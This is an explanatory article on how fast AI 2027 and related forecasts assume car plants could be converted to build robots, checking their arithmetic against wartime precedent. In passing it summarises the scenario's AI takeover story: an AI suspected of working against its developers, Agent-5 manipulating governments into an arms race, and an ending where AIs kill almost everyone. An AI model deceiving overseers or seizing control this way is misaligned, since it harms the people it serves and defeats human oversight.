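# How fast AI 2027 and similar AGI scenarios assume car factories can be converted to build robots

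## What does AI 2027 say will happen to car factories?

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might overtake people at every kind of intellectual work and then, within about a year, start to remake heavy industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Late in the scenario, superintelligent AI systems, which are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, take over the running of factories. They convert existing plants, such as American car plants, to make robots, and output reaches a million robots a month before the end of 2028.

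AI 2027 has two endings, and the industrial build-up happens in both. They share the same story up to October 2027. By then a fictional American company, OpenBrain, depends on an AI that some of its own researchers suspect of working against them, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using it, and the story closes in 2030 with the AIs killing almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop, OpenBrain rebuilds its systems so that humans can follow their reasoning, and the American AIs end up on the human side. AI 2027's team wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful route from the same starting point.

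In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe the scenario as "something like our mode" and put their median somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, and the median is the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having arrived. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its mode, so they could call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI would probably come after it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to get the large points right and then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. The large points he named were timelines, misalignment (AIs ending up with goals their makers did not intend) and government involvement. He did not name robot production, so the figure of a million robots a month is probably best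 read as one of the details, though the authors gave reasons for it.

The authors' dates have moved twice since then, first later and then earlier. Between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI slipped from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, pulled those medians about a year and a half closer, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened them slightly again, judging that reality was moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. (The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, has a year in its title that is easy to mistake for a new forecast. It describes what the authors think should happen,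 a US–China deal that holds superintelligence back until 2040, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) explains.)

The claim about factories is that conversion would go this fast if superintelligences directed the work. None of this settles that claim, and one can judge it in 2026 without knowing whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2045. A delay might make it a little easier to defend, since the world would probably have more robot factories to start from.

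The claim also needs a defense separate from the case for fast AI progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguishes the bottlenecks that skeptics expect to hold back AI itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those they expect to hold back automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. The scenario's answer on computing power is that smarter researchers use it more efficiently. That may be right, but it would not shorten the time needed to install a press line.

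### The race ending

In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts using a system called Agent-5 internally in November 2027, running 400,000 copies with a shared memory. By December the most powerful people in Congress, the cabinet and the military can talk to it directly, and many do for hours a day. In an AXRP interview, Lifland summarizes the sequence as an intelligence explosion in 2027 followed by an industrial explosion in 2028.

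In AI 2027, the industrial buildup begins as an arms race. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using its AIs to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones (SEZs), where they waive ordinary regulation and an AI acts as central planner for new factories and laboratories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and equity.

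In AI 2027, human workers install the factory machines because few robots exist at this stage. Agent-5 instructs the workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of factory construction. The designs are generations ahead of anything the workers would know how to build on their own.

Most of the new capacity makes more manufacturing capacity, and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million new robots a month. AI Futures Project adds that the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and that it actually doubles faster because it can trade with the human economy. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they expect this trade effect to be huge early on, when the human economy still has plenty to "cannibalize". A car plant that is idle or can be bought would be a good example.

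AI 2027 puts a little over a year between the arrival of Agent-5 and the production of a million robots a month. It gives no month for the founding of the zones, but it introduces them after a passage set in mid-2028. If they are founded then, they have only about six months to reach that rate.

The race ending of AI 2027 describes new factories inside the special economic zones. But the plan to convert existing factories appears in an explanatory box beside the story, and the figures for car plants appear only in the slowdown ending.

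### The slowdown ending is faster

The slowdown in the slowdown ending applies to AI training. On robots this ending is the quicker of the two.

In February 2028 of the scenario, OpenBrain has a system called Safer-3 that is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the United States and China both announce new special economic zones. Robot design proceeds at superhuman speed, but "the bottleneck is physical" because somebody still has to buy and assemble equipment, then make and move the machines. AI 2027 estimates that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so a buyer who converted 10% of the country's car factories might get 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts doing this. It can pay for the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares (half a percent would be $50 billion), and the owners are eager to sell or become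 partners.

AI 2027 then has output "projected to reach a million units a month by mid-year". That is about half a year earlier than in the race ending, and only four or five months after the buying begins. It is also ten times the output that AI 2027's own calculation gives for the converted car plants, so most of the robots would have to come from somewhere else. The difference between the endings is slightly less stark because the million is a projection in this ending and an outcome in the race ending, though the zones are already running by May. The mismatch may simply be because the two endings were written separately.

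A second difference is that the slowdown ending starts the conversion in February but doesn't announce superintelligence until April, with Safer-4. In a footnote defending the mid-year figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that it is "a faster conversion of assembly lines than has happened historically" and justify it by saying that superintelligences are directing the process from top to bottom. So for the first couple of months, the AI directing the conversion is slightly weaker than their justification requires. Given how capable Safer-3 is supposed to be, this is a small inconsistency.

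AI 2027 describes the work in much the same way in both endings. By May 2028, AIs are watching every factory worker through cameras and explaining exactly how to install each piece of equipment, while other copies phone every current and potential supplier. In June, factories around the world run day and night with shifts of newly recruited workers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use "a million robots a month" to mean the total across all the new kinds of robot, including self-driving vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, which are robots of roughly human shape. They add that many of the robots do not move around at all and would be better described as machine tools, such as a new sort of metal 3D printer. The total is therefore a poor guide to how hard the target is, because a factory needs very different capabilities to build an automated drill than to build a walking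 machine with working hands. It is also not quite clear whether the million covers the United States alone or China as well. The calculation about car plants is for the United States, but the race ending introduces the figure just after describing zones in both countries.

### "Something similar, except faster"

AI 2027 makes most of its argument about factory conversion in a box titled "Robot economy doubling times", which accompanies both endings. The box starts from the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and redirected raw materials and transport to match. The authors imagine "something similar, except faster", with superintelligences in charge. In a footnote, they estimate that it would be about five times faster, but say they are very uncertain.

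Under the plan, the converted factories mass-produce robots that are better and cheaper than today's. These robots help build newer, more efficient factories, which make more sophisticated robots. The cycle repeats until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own sources of raw materials and energy. After the initial conversions, all the factories are newly built, increasingly by robots.

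AI Futures Project offers some reference points for how fast the loop could go. The modern human economy doubles about every twenty years, and a few countries, such as China, have doubled theirs in under ten. A car plant today produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy could copy itself about as quickly. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. The group's scenario has growth accelerating by about one and a half orders of magnitude over a few years, which cuts the doubling time from twenty years to seven or eight months. It does not assume anything close to the biological speeds for 2028.

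These comparisons concern how fast an industry can grow once it works. The car factory comparison describes a plant already running at full output, with its tools and suppliers in place. It doesn't cover how long the plant would take to switch from cars to another product. The box's only basis for that is the wartime precedent.

### What conversion involves, and three ways to time it

Converting a factory, or retooling it, means changing it to make a different product. The building, power supply, loading docks and usually most of the workforce stay, but much of the equipment that touches the product must be replaced. In a car plant, this includes the dies that press sheet metal into doors and roofs, the fixtures that hold panels in place for welding, and the welding robots' programs. Engineers must settle the new design well enough to know what each station on the line will do, and then order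 the tools, many of which outside firms make to order. Crews remove the old line and install the new one, while buyers look for suppliers of parts that cars don't use and check that the parts are good enough. Staff then train, build a trial batch and fix any problems. Some of this work can happen in parallel, but nobody can test a line before its tools arrive. The alternative is a greenfield plant, a new factory on an empty site, which also requires land, foundations and utility connections but lets engineers lay out the floor to suit the product. In both cases, the first finished unit is followed by a ramp-up, the period in which output rises to the planned rate as workers learn their stations and the line stops less often.

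The speed of a conversion can be measured in at least three ways. *Time to first unit* is the time from the decision to convert until the first finished product leaves the plant. *Time to full rate* is the time from the same decision until the plant reaches its planned output. The *annual growth multiplier* is total output in one year divided by total output the year before, regardless of when the decision was made.

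A hypothetical plant shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a company decides on January 1 to convert a car plant to make 10,000 robots a month. The first robots come off the line in July, and output climbs evenly until it reaches 10,000 a month the following June. Time to first unit is six months, and time to full rate is about a year and a half. The plant makes 17,500 robots in the first calendar year and 107,500 in the second, an annual growth multiplier of about six. If the tools arrive late and the first robots come in December, with the same twelve-month climb afterwards, both times are five months longer. The plant then makes only about 830 robots in the first year and 74,000 in the second, an annual growth multiplier of nearly ninety. The slower conversion has the higher multiplier because its first-year output is so close to zero.

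Much of the dispute over the scenario comes from mixing these measures. One person may say that a plant switched over in six months and another that the same plant took a year and a half, while a third cites its sixfold growth as evidence for either figure. The scenario's headline figure, a million robots a month by a certain date, is a rate of output, so it should be compared with the time to full rate across a whole industry rather than at one plant. A doubling time of a year is a growth figure, equivalent to an annual multiplier of two. AI 2027 applies its fivefold gain over wartime to "the conversion process" without specifying which measure of time it uses.

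## How did the authors arrive at about a year?

The AI Futures Project published supplements to AI 2027 on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, but none on factories. The reasoning behind the robot figures is scattered across a comment Kokotajlo wrote before publication, some footnotes, and what he and Alexander said afterwards. These sources contain two calculations that both arrive at about a year. Kokotajlo's starts from how fast wartime output grew, and Alexander's from how long a single bomber plant took.

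### Kokotajlo's growth rates

In January 2025, three months before AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo commented on a post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an article for the nonprofit, Todd calculates that the cars the world makes each year weigh as much as roughly a billion robots. Kokotajlo wanted a closer look at how long it would take to convert car factories, and offered some "wild guesses".

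He began with a world without superintelligence, in which people wanted humanoid robots as badly as the Allies had wanted planes in World War II. After a quick look at the data, he thought that combat aircraft production had risen about tenfold in one to two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. He inferred that humanoid production might rise tenfold a year for a couple of years, and suggested it could go from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years.

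Five tenfold increases do turn 10,000 into a billion, but the wartime pattern he had just described is slower. Two years of tenfold growth followed by annual doubling would give only 8 million robots a year after five years, and reaching a billion would take about twelve. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years running "sounds like a lot", and that wartime industry had not quite achieved it.

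Even one year of tenfold growth may be too fast. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looked at sudden surges in demand, including wartime mobilization and drone production in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production growth rates rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase for robots would mean output doubling every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for more mature types. Tenfold growth in a year means doubling about every three and a half months. Epoch AI is unsure whether its historical cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robotics, and humanoid production is growing quickly from a tiny base, so a tenfold year is possible, but it would be hard to repeat from a larger base.

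Kokotajlo then added superintelligence and a government willing to waive red tape. He imagined an AI taking in everything that companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics had learned over two decades, and producing within a week a plan to refit existing factories. Carrying out the plan would take six months and bring production to about a million slightly improved robots a year. Production would thus grow a hundredfold in half a year, four times faster than in his human-only case, where the same growth takes two years.

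Kokotajlo's overall guess was that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. His human-only figure was five years, which implies a fivefold speed-up, the same factor later used in AI 2027. Todd agreed that another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible. Kokotajlo found it easier to imagine things going faster than slower. He thought he should perhaps also correct for biases pushing the other way, but decided to "hand-wave and hope it cancels out".

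AI 2027 assumes a much lower volume, one million robots a month, whereas a billion a year is about 83 million a month. At Kokotajlo's growth rate of tenfold a year, a human-run mobilization starting from 10,000 robots a year would reach a million a month in about three years, and a fivefold speed-up would cut that to a little over seven months. On the slower wartime pattern, where output grows tenfold a year for two years and then doubles annually, the human effort would take about five and a half years and the accelerated one about thirteen months. Correcting his growth rate therefore doesn't rule out "about a year", and the estimate depends much more on the fivefold speed-up.

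### Alexander's three years

Alexander gave the other calculation in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on the same day as AI 2027. He said that he and Kokotajlo had argued over whether output could reach a million robots a month within a year of superintelligences first wanting them. The fastest conversion the team could find in history was the American car industry's switch to bombers, which took about three years from the decision until factories were producing a bomber an hour. He thought superintelligence could make the conversion three times faster "if everything goes right".

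The most explicit derivation any of the authors has given for the one-year figure is 36 months divided by three.

In his written version for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander identifies the bomber plant as Willow Run, which Ford built for bombers at the government's request, so it may not count as a conversion. His three years is the time a single plant took to reach its full rate. A bomber an hour is at most about 730 a month, while a million robots a month is nearly 1,400 an hour. His calculation estimates only how long conversion takes, and he refers readers to Todd's article for the number of robots.

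Applying one plant's conversion time to a whole industry assumes that many plants can convert at once without slowing each other down. Alexander attributes Willow Run's speed to near-unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. Some of these are hard to provide to every plant. A government can give one plant priority for machine tools, but if it converts fifty at once, most of them have to wait unless the toolmakers expand too.

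### Is the factor three or five?

In the race ending's footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland call a fivefold speed-up "a reasonable guess" for a conversion run by a million superintelligences, with bottlenecks already taken into account. Dividing Alexander's thirty-six months by five gives 7.2 months. Alexander's threefold speed-up applies if everything goes right, whereas the larger fivefold one is supposed to be realistic.

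The dates in AI 2027 match neither factor consistently. The table compares them with Alexander's three-year baseline.

| What is being timed | Months to full rate | Speed-up over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's podcast estimate | 12 | 3 |
| The fivefold guess in the footnote | 7.2 | 5 |
| Race ending, from Agent-5's first use in November 2027 | about 13 | just under 3 |
| Race ending, from the zones, if they begin in mid-2028 | about 6 | about 6 |
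| Slowdown ending, from February 2028 to mid-year | 4 to 5 | 7 to 9 |

Different starting points could explain much of the disagreement. Alexander counts from when the superintelligences begin to want robots, so his estimate includes the time they spend on designs and on persuading governments and factory owners. If the factor of five covers only the work on the factories, that work would take about seven months, leaving nearly five months for the preparations. This fits the race ending fairly well, since Agent-5 spends the first half of 2028 gaining influence before the zones appear. It doesn't explain the slowdown ending, which is faster than either factor allows.

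Kokotajlo and Alexander may also have started from different precedents. In January Kokotajlo had reduced five years of human effort to one, while Alexander reduced three years to one. Their agreement on a year would then be partly a coincidence.

Kokotajlo's later account to 80,000 Hours makes this second explanation a bit more likely. He said they were estimating how fast one can "transform the economy when you have a lot of political will", which is much broader than refitting a plant. For the human baseline, he mentioned that American bomber production grew by orders of magnitude. He also said Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, up from a few hundred at the start of the war, though he wasn't sure of the starting figure. Both examples show how much production grew, not how long it took to convert a factory.

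He then argued that if Elon Musk can build up industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That makes it at least four times faster than the other industrialists, which he raised to "maybe like five times faster overall". Kokotajlo acknowledged that they had no data on this measure. The baseline for this estimate is other leading industrialists. If the people who ran the wartime program were already as fast as Musk, only the second doubling applies, and Alexander's three years would shrink to eighteen months.

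These explanations don't make clear which factor the authors would defend today, or what they would apply it to. The difference between a factor of three and a factor of five probably matters less than it seems to, because the inputs are so rough. Both factors are guesses about a kind of manager that has never existed, and the authors present them as guesses.

### "Only 4x" Tesla

To give Patel a sense of scale, Alexander said that Tesla makes about a quarter of a million cars a month and called a million robots a month "an amazing scale up in a year". Kokotajlo replied that it was "only 4x", and that the car figure was for Tesla alone.

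The scenario's target of a million robots a month would be four times Tesla's output only if Tesla made 250,000 vehicles a month, or 3 million a year. Tesla reported deliveries of about 1.8 million vehicles in 2024, or roughly 150,000 a month, so the target was closer to seven times its output. In another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the capacity of Tesla's Shanghai factory at 750,000 vehicles a year. Matching the target in units would take sixteen factories of that size.

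The mistake doesn't weaken the argument much, because Kokotajlo's point was that a million units a month is an ordinary volume for the car industry. He is right, since American plants already make about that many vehicles a month, and a humanoid robot weighs far less than a car.

A larger problem is that the robot industry starts from a much smaller base than Tesla's car output. In his January comment, Kokotajlo put humanoid production at about 10,000 a year. Reaching 12 million a year would be a 1,200-fold increase, even if the buildings and presses for part of it already exist. AI 2027's figure also includes vehicles and specialized factory equipment, which have much larger starting bases. The fourfold comparison makes sense if car capacity can become robot capacity with little loss, but the conversion estimate is supposed to establish that.

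### Money, government backing and factories

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the superintelligences would need money, government support and factories, and predicts that they would get all of them. (Talent, he adds, would be no issue.)

He thinks the money would be easy to raise because anyone offered a share in a superintelligence would take it. Kokotajlo made the same argument to 80,000 Hours, describing investment that grows in stages. Investors who won't risk a trillion dollars on data centers may risk $100 billion, and if that pays off, they will put up the trillion. By the time superintelligence exists, investors would have earned back their money many times over and would be eager to pay for robots.

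Government support comes from the race with China. Alexander supposes that full automation might make an economy grow 50% a year, compared with 25% for half-hearted automation. At those rates, a country that held back for more than a year or so would fall hopelessly behind a rival that didn't. He also expects superintelligences to be very good at persuasion, though the race might be enough without it. He conceded to Patel that without an arms race, the AIs would be more likely to wait in their data centers for permission to act.

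Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, objected that plenty of profitable technologies spread slowly because of lobbying, regulation and people's reluctance to change, and asked how much he expected this to slow things down. "Enormously," he replied. "That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." When she brought up the rules on which factories can make which robots, he suggested that the wartime record already reflected their effect.

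That reply works only if the politics resemble those of the war. The wartime figures include the delays that remained after the government had made bombers a national priority. They don't include the time it took to make them one, or the US environmental and planning rules adopted since the 1940s. In AI 2027, factories avoid those rules by operating in special economic zones. The one-year estimate therefore accounts for regulation only under an emergency government, and it should be longer if the government treats robots as an ordinary industry.

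### Could an AI company just buy the carmakers?

Alexander calls the supply of factories "maybe overdetermined", meaning the AIs would get them in several different ways. His evidence is that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. If it wanted to buy Ford, he writes, it "could do it tomorrow".

The comparison is reasonable as a point about wealth, and it would be stronger for AI 2027's far richer OpenBrain. But OpenAI's valuation by private investors isn't cash, so it would have to borrow the money, raise it, or persuade Ford's shareholders to accept OpenAI shares. A takeover also needs shareholder approval and usually a competition review, which can take months, and the whole plan allows only twelve. The partnerships that AI 2027 also allows for would probably be quicker. The comparison also leaves out the many American car plants owned by foreign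 companies such as Toyota, Honda and BMW.

If the sale does go through, the buyer will have buildings, presses and a power supply, but will still need people who can make robots. The existing workers may stay, but they know how to build cars, and running the plant day and night takes more workers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company could hire people who know nothing about construction and have AI coach them by phone. The coaching could cut training time a lot if the instructions are good and enough people want the jobs, but someone would still have to recruit the workers and house those who move.

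The suppliers are harder to acquire. Carmakers buy many of their parts from other companies, so a buyer of Ford would not also get the firms that make its seats or brakes. A robot plant also has little use for some car parts, such as seats. Kokotajlo says a robot's components and materials are "probably similar" to a car's. If he's right, many existing suppliers could adapt. Otherwise, the new owner would have to find or create other suppliers while converting the plant, and each of them would have to order its own tools.

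Permits could also delay a conversion, because they cover the work a factory does now, and a new process or a bigger power connection may need new ones. The special economic zones are supposed to remove this delay. But Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that the AIs might at first be limited to existing car factories, "probably in Detroit or somewhere", with human workers in a normal city. He expects the zones to be more useful at the next stage, when the AIs can fill empty land with new plants. That would leave the early conversions under ordinary rules just when, in the scenario, they have to go fastest. He suggests that small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit might help. A government in an arms race might well agree to them, but the factories would still have neighbors and depend on the city's sewers and the local power grid.

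The argument about buying carmakers makes it plausible that the price of the plants would not stop the conversion. It doesn't show how long the work would take after the purchase, so that figure has to come entirely from the wartime estimate.

### How confident are the authors?

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he is skeptical of the speed of automation, but that Kokotajlo and the other forecasters have done careful research and he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics". He told Patel that he saw about a 20% chance of things going as fast as the scenario describes, and that the pace was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median.

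He gave the 20% while discussing how quickly superintelligence could transform technology in general, so it isn't a probability for the factories alone. If the 20% requires every step to happen on schedule, the chance that the factories are converted on schedule should be at least as high. Still, he gave the clearest derivation of the one-year figure, and he considers that pace possible and worth preparing for, but not the most likely outcome.

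Kokotajlo is more confident, and told Patel he was "relatively bullish" on getting an impressive robot economy within a year, because several companies already make humanoid robots and there are car factories to convert. He was less sure about more exotic technology such as nanobots, which the scenario brings in later. He said superintelligences might need several years, or less than one, to gain practical experience through factories and experiments.

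He also asked Patel to suppose that an army of superintelligences exists in early 2028 and the president is eager to put them to work. When would there be enough automated factories and robots for the economy to keep running if all the humans died? Patel guessed around 2040. Kokotajlo summed up their disagreement as ten years versus one, and said he thought they agreed on the core model, in which the AIs learn by building things and the process goes faster than it would under people. A self-sustaining economy is a much harder target than a million robots a month, so Patel's guess doesn't translate directly into a date for converted car plants. But Patel had accepted both the superintelligence and the political support for the sake of argument, and he still expected the physical work to take about ten times as long as Kokotajlo did.

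## What do other scenarios and forecasts assume?

The plan to convert car plants is older than AI 2027. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on its model of AI progress, described it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. Later forecasters have kept parts of his version and changed others, and some of their forecasts hardly rely on car plants.

### Shulman's billion robots

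Shulman noted that the robot industry makes only a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year, and that the better ones cost around $50,000. The car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year and takes in over $2 trillion. He said that if it switched to robots and kept producing the same weight of machinery, it could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He used the same wartime precedent as AI 2027, and noted that American industry, without superhuman management, had needed several years to convert.

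In Shulman's scenario, AIs also start by relying on human workers, coaching untrained people through headsets and smartphones much as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. Shulman thought hands would be the scarcest part of a robot because companies make them in very small numbers, partly for lack of software that can use them.

He expected the robots to be doing more physical work than all of humanity in less than a year, after which their numbers would double in months. It isn't clear when that year starts. A billion robots working around the clock could cover the shifts of about three billion people, so one year of production at the full rate would be roughly enough. That suggests he was counting from when the car plants had already switched over. He gave no separate figure for how long the switch would take.

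Shulman also raised a cost that the other accounts mostly omit. A company normally spreads the price of a factory over about ten years of output. If the whole industrial system has to double in one year, the company has to recover that price within the year, which raises the capital cost per robot about tenfold. He thought savings on wages and gains from scale would make up for this. Using an existing car plant would avoid some of the cost because the building is already paid for.

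### Todd's arithmetic

Todd said his January 2025 article contained little new for anyone who had followed Shulman for years. His contribution was to set out the calculation so that others could check it. He wrote the article in a personal capacity, and 80,000 Hours republished it.

The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight of robots would be 1.7 billion a year. Todd assumes that half the capacity is lost in the switch, which leaves about 840 million, and he rounds this to a billion a year. He thinks car plants could reach that rate "perhaps in under five years".

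The weights can be used to estimate how large the converted industry would be, but not how long conversion would take. Todd's only evidence for the five years is that carmakers switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years" during the war. AI 2027 relies on the same precedent, so his estimate isn't independent support for its estimate.

Todd spends more of the article on why there would be demand for so many robots. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, a thousandfold increase would bring the price of a humanoid from about $100,000 down to $10,000. A robot at that price, working around the clock for three years, would cost 40 cents an hour in hardware. Todd assumes the robots can replace manual workers, and he expects much weaker demand if their performance is "janky".

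The article also gives an idea of how much time converting car factories saves. There were many years in which Tesla roughly doubled its car output from the year before. If robot makers doubled their output every year without using car plants, they would need 17 years to get from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. If they grew 30% a year, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, they would need about 44 years.

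Todd guesses that a scale-up assisted by superintelligence could go 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, which would cut his five years to between six months and two and a half years. Kokotajlo's guess of one year, in his comment under the post, falls inside this range, but so would almost any estimate from someone who takes superintelligence seriously.

### What readers corrected

One reader pointed out that people would still want cars, and would want them more as fewer were made. Todd replied that converting only half the factories would still allow half a billion robots a year, and that halving the figure hardly matters in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

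The same reader was content to count by the kilogram but wanted a large adjustment, because a humanoid has more motors and joints than a whole car. A second reader added that a humanoid's parts are packed more densely, so making one needs more machine time. Todd accepted a factor of two for this and said he should have included it. He thought other things might offset it, because many robots will be lighter than a humanoid and light parts are apparently easier to work with. Both the factor of two and the 50% loss he had already assumed are guesses.

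If both corrections apply in full, Todd's figure drops to about 210 million robots a year, which is still more than seventeen times AI 2027's target of a million a month.

Lithium worried Todd more. He repeated, but did not try to settle, a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. That is probably too pessimistic. Todd puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus humanoid at 0.3 kW, so eight hours on one charge would take 2.4 kWh, about a twenty-fifth of a typical electric car's battery. A billion such robots would need as much battery capacity as 40 million electric cars, perhaps twice the number sold worldwide in a year. AI 2027's annual rate of 12 million robots would need the battery capacity of about half a million cars.

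The reader who raised machine time also argued, in the other direction, that robots building robot factories should dominate the growth and that the estimate left this out. Todd doubted that this would matter much at first, because there are plenty of human workers to hire. It would matter once a company could no longer find enough of them. In AI 2027, too, people install the first lines and robots take over afterwards.

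### Weighing a factory's output

Kokotajlo and Lifland also reason from weight. Their footnote on Tesla's Shanghai plant puts its output at 750,000 vehicles a year, or about 1.5 million tons of cars, to support the claim that a car plant produces its own weight in under a year. The vehicle count is now a little low. The plant made roughly 851,000 vehicles in 2025, according to eWeek's *Tesla Eyes Shanghai Gigafactory for Humanoid Robot Production*, and the local authority, Lin-gang Special Area, gives a capacity of over 950,000.

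The problem with comparing the plant's output to its own weight is that the output includes what other companies produced, while the factory's weight leaves out everything they needed to produce it. A car plant mostly assembles parts made elsewhere. Steel, glass, tires and seats come in by truck and leave as part of a car. If Tesla paid a supplier to press all its body panels, the Shanghai plant would do less of the work and still ship 1.5 million tons a year. According to Lin-gang's figures, over 95% of the plant's components come from local sources, but those sources include many other factories. To copy itself, the plant would also need copies of its suppliers and of the companies that make its presses and welding robots.

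Converting a car factory also depends on its suppliers. In a comment under the original version of the 80,000 Hours article, a reader objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Large car plants rely on nearby suppliers for motors, pumps and seats, those suppliers rely on others, and a shortage of one part, such as memory chips, can stop the line. The reader expected robots to take twenty years to get from the laboratory to mass production. That figure is only a guess, but car plants' dependence on the region around them is hard to dispute.

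Converting car output to robots by weight also gives a very different answer from assuming one robot per car. By Todd's method, 1.5 million tons of cars a year becomes more than nine million humanoids, even after the 50% loss, so the equivalent of one and a third Shanghai plants could meet AI 2027's target. If a converted plant makes one robot for each car it used to make, the same target takes sixteen plants. AI 2027 uses the one-for-one rule when it converts 10% of American car plants, so its assumption on this point is far more cautious than Todd's.

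Which rule is more accurate depends on what limits the converted line's output. If the limit is how much metal the plant can process, it should produce robots much faster than it produced cars. If the limit is how many joints it can assemble and test, it might produce robots more slowly than cars, and sixteen plants would be too few. Tesla may eventually provide some evidence. Tesla's China president said in April 2026 that the Shanghai plant would contribute to products such as robots, according to TechNode's *Tesla considers humanoid robot production at Shanghai Gigafactory* (2026), but the company has given no date or volume.

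### Forethought's three phases

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, came out a month after AI 2027 and measures production in dollars rather than by weight, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. It compares the value that American manufacturing adds in a year, about $2.6 trillion in 2022, with the $5.4 trillion of physical capital it uses. (The paper's note has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently by mistake.) At that rate, manufacturing would need about two years to produce as much capital as it has. Value added excludes what a company buys from others, so a car plant's figure doesn't include the seats it buys from suppliers.

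Forethought thinks AI management might cut the two years by a factor of two to four. After allowing for other errors in both directions, it estimates that the number of robots would double in a year or less. This is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate from weight and uses a better measure, though the factor for AI management is again a guess.

The note divides the industrial explosion into three phases. In the first, AI-directed human labor, people still do the physical work while AIs coach them and plan production. Forethought estimates that workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that there might be twice as many manual workers once AI has taken over office jobs. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold. In the second phase, fully autonomous robot factories, machines do all the work, including making more machines. A whole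 set of factories can copy itself, though no single robot can. The third phase is nanotechnology, in which very small machines might double in number in days or weeks.

Forethought expects existing plants and equipment to switch to making robots in a transition between the human labor and robot factory stages. By the time the supply of old plants runs out, better technology should have made new ones cheaper to build. Until then, building new plants is a serious constraint, because a complex factory now takes one or two years to build, and doubling the robot population in five months would require building factories in weeks.

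Forethought's early production estimates are more cautious than AI 2027's. Forethought expects that it will take years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after someone develops perfect ones. In AI 2027, production reaches a million robots a month about a year after Agent-5 arrives. Some of the gap exists because AI 2027 also counts vehicles and machine tools as robots.

Forethought isn't fully consistent about speed, either. The main text of its note puts the first doubling at around a year, while the appendix ends with an estimate of a few years. Forethought calls the note rough, so perhaps readers shouldn't rely on either figure. But the difference between one year and three is as large as the whole speed-up that Alexander attributed to superintelligence.

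Damon Binder, whom Forethought credits with suggesting the value-added approach, has since taken it further. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the method, which starts from tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, then adds how much equipment each one needs and how fast that equipment wears out. These data are used to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The calculation includes every supplier, so it avoids the problem with Shanghai's tonnage.

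This growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, with far more capacity for making machines than today's. The next part of the series estimates that energy production could double within roughly four years of full automation, by which time the mix would be mostly right, and that the second doubling would take about half as long. Converting car plants is one way to change the mix, and these estimates imply that growth is slower while the mix is changing. The comparison with AI 2027 is loose, because the scenario's zones are only part of the economy and the series assumes that every industry keeps its present techniques.

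### Kokotajlo after AI 2027

Kokotajlo still relied on car plants when Rodriguez interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in September 2025. As in AI 2027, the products went well beyond humanoids. He mentioned mining and construction robots and ore-processing equipment, and said the owner of a superintelligence would choose whatever mix of products helped it build more factories fastest. He thought AIs would learn to control robot bodies very quickly, and that producing enough bodies would be "more of a bottleneck".

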